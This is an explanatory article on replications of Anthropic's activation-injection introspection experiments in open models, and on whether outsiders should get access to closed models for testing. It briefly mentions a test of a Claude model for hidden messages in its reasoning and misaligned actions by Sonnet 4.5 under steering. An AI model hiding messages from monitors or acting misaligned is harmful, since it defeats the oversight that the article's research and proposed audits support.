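Outsiders also take up work that laboratories start. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic tested whether Claude models could notice changes to their own activations. The experimenter told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into it, then steered it with a vector for a concept such as bread and asked whether it noticed anything. At the best layer and steering strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept about 20% of the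 time. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's production models never reported one.

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat this on Claude, so other researchers used open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Counting only coherent responses, Qwen reported 54% of injections at the best layer and Llama reported 32%. Neither reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the actual false alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

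The models were much worse at naming the concept, and got it right at most 14% of the time at any layer. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 75% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. Even a correct answer may not come from identifying the concept, because a model steered towards bread tends to talk about bread.

The control questions also give reason for caution about the detection figures. At one of the settings where Qwen seemed most sensitive to injections, steering also led it to say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect. But at many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to report an injection in another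 model as in itself.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a more basic objection. In the original design, an injection is the only unusual thing that happens, so a model could succeed by detecting anything odd. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer, the models still couldn't tell manipulated prompts from injections.

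*Latent Introspection* (2026) replies that a strange prompt also changes a model's activations, so the model may have access to its own state and be confused only about the cause. In the paper's experiment, the steering is removed before the question is asked. The model then identifies the concept by giving its number in a shuffled list, so a tendency to say "bread" wouldn't help it answer correctly. The paper accepts that simple anomaly detection could still explain at least part of its results.

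Singh and colleagues also point out that, if these tests measure introspection, Llama-3.1-70B is much better at it than Claude. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Claude had to name the concept to count toward Anthropic's 20%, while Llama only had to report an injection.

Open models also let researchers study the mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced it in Gemma3-27B, where one set of features makes the model answer "no" by default. An injected vector activates other features that suppress the first set, allowing the model to answer "yes". Removing the refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The Claude study had similarly found that some older Claude models did better in versions trained to avoid refusals.

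The same researchers used public checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B to find out when the ability appears during training. Before the model was trained on pairs of better and worse responses, it was no more likely to report an injection when there was one than when there wasn't. After that training, it detected some injections and almost never gave a false alarm. Repeating the training with the pairs shuffled removed the benefit. The researchers could not have run this experiment with only the finished model.

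Smaller models seem not to report injections. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, their answers distinguished real interventions from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, almost exactly chance. Yet in the two models with the most carefully calibrated interventions, a probe on the same activations detected the interventions with 96% and 75% accuracy. A model trained to report interventions did so almost perfectly, so the test could detect the ability.

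These results don't necessarily conflict with those from larger models. Lederman and Mahowald found that when their models denied an injection, the middle layers often still favoured "yes" much more than they did when there was no injection. Ferrara found that Qwen2.5-7B's answer never varied, but its stated confidence was lower after an intervention. A model may register a change and fail to report it, and how often that happens could depend on size, training and the kind of intervention.

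The replications show that the basic effect isn't unique to Claude, but not whether Claude's reports also come from a general sense that something is odd. Finding out would require running Singh and colleagues' extra condition on Claude, which only Anthropic can do.

### Should outsiders have more access?

Laboratories have good reasons to keep their weights private. The weights are valuable, and a company that releases them can't take them back. Bau, who wants outsiders to have more access, gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion. After its developer published the weights, people used it to make sexual images of children. Bau also accepts that companies have legitimate concerns about secrecy.

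Giving outsiders access to activations is less risky than releasing the weights, and a company can limit that access. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. If all outside users together could download only 10 gigabytes a day, copying the model would take at least 200 days, and the company would have time to notice. A download limit doesn't protect every secret, since even a single activation vector reveals the model's width. But most of the tests described so far need to return only a few numbers, such as a probe's error rate, and those reveal very little.

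The shortage of staff time is harder to solve. Somebody has to check the code, adapt it to the company's systems and look into odd results, often in the busy weeks before a release. Anthropic sometimes limits even its own tests for this reason. It tested an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.5 for hidden messages in its reasoning, and didn't repeat the test on the final version because that would have taken too many resources.

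The strongest argument for outside access is that nobody can check the results without it. Anthropic chose the vectors, scenarios and steering strengths in its experiments on evaluation awareness, and outsiders can't test whether other reasonable choices would have given different results. They also can't tell how many experiments a company ran but didn't report. Anthropic has published unflattering results, including misaligned actions by Sonnet 4.5 under steering, so there is no clear sign that it hides bad news, but readers can't confirm that it doesn't.

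The company that owns a model also decides which questions about it get answered. Peiris's proposed test of emotion vectors, for example, can't go ahead unless Anthropic chooses to run it. This control has limited the work on introspection, where the most useful criticisms of the Claude result came from people who could test them only on other models.

### Structured access, fellowships and the EU code

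In 2023, Bucknall and Trager proposed structured access, in which researchers use an interface that shows them more than a commercial service does, while the company keeps the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed NNsight partly to meet the need for such an interface. Bau suggests that neutral hosts could one day run closed models in the same way, with contracts and download limits to prevent theft.

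A company would probably have to restrict NNsight before using it like this. The package lets researchers read and change a model's weights as well as access its activations, which is convenient for open models but could expose weights that a company wants to keep secret. A restricted version could allow patching, steering and probes but block any request that reads the weights. In 2024, Bau described audits of closed models as a future use, and NDIF still contrasts its service with the limited access that companies offer to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini.

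Fellowships connect outside researchers with a laboratory's staff. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, and its advisers included Anthropic researchers. It studied open models and its code is public, so others can repeat the work. Fellows may get good advice and still not answer the original question about Claude. If they studied Claude's internals, the laboratory would have more people to run tests, but outsiders would be no better able to check the results.

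The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in principle. It calls for signatories with the most capable models to give evaluators access that suits their methods, which can include activations and gradients where appropriate. Companies still have considerable discretion, and the code doesn't entitle academics to run patching experiments on any model they choose.

### A request that a laboratory could run unchanged

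Outsiders could make better use of a laboratory's limited time by sending it a complete experiment. The table sketches a request to run Singh and colleagues' extra condition on Claude, using illustrative numbers.

| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | The released version of Claude Opus 4.1, in its normal chat format |
| Prediction | With three possible answers, Claude says "injection" more often after a real injection than after a prompt that makes it dwell on the same concept |
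| Failure | The difference is below 10 percentage points |
| Vectors | 60 concepts, with the contrasting prompts for computing each vector in Claude |
| Settings | Try five layers, given as fractions of the model's depth, and four strengths on ten concepts, then fix the best pair |
| Conditions | No change, injection, manipulated prompt, random vector of equal length, and injection with a question whose answer is plainly no |
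| Sample | Ten responses for each of the other 50 concepts in every condition |
| Scoring | The grader's full instructions and a rule for excluding garbled responses |
| Results to return | The number of each answer and of excluded responses, by concept and condition |
| Publication | All results and any changes to the plan, whatever the outcome |

The request includes recipes for the vectors because outsiders can't compute vectors for Claude. It also includes a rule for choosing the layer and strength, since settings from an open model may not work in Claude. Without the rule, the laboratory would have to choose the settings itself and could unintentionally pick the ones that give the most welcome result.

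The main test needs 2,500 responses, which is a small job for a company that serves millions of users. With 500 responses per condition, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points if the responses were independent. Responses about the same concept tend to resemble one another, so the real uncertainty would be larger, and the analysis should treat each concept as a unit.

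The outsiders should run the entire request on an open model, for example through NDIF, before sending it to the laboratory. This would catch most programming errors and reveal unclear instructions. The laboratory would still have to connect the code to its own systems, but it wouldn't have to make any scientific decisions.

The request should also say in advance what each result would mean. A clear difference would count against the idea that Claude notices only that something is odd, though Singh and colleagues argue that it still wouldn't establish introspection in the strong sense. If there were no difference, Claude might still have access to its own state but misjudge the cause, as *Latent Introspection* suggests.

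Finally, the outsiders could publish the request before the laboratory runs the test. The laboratory could still refuse, but everyone could see which tests it had declined or never reported.
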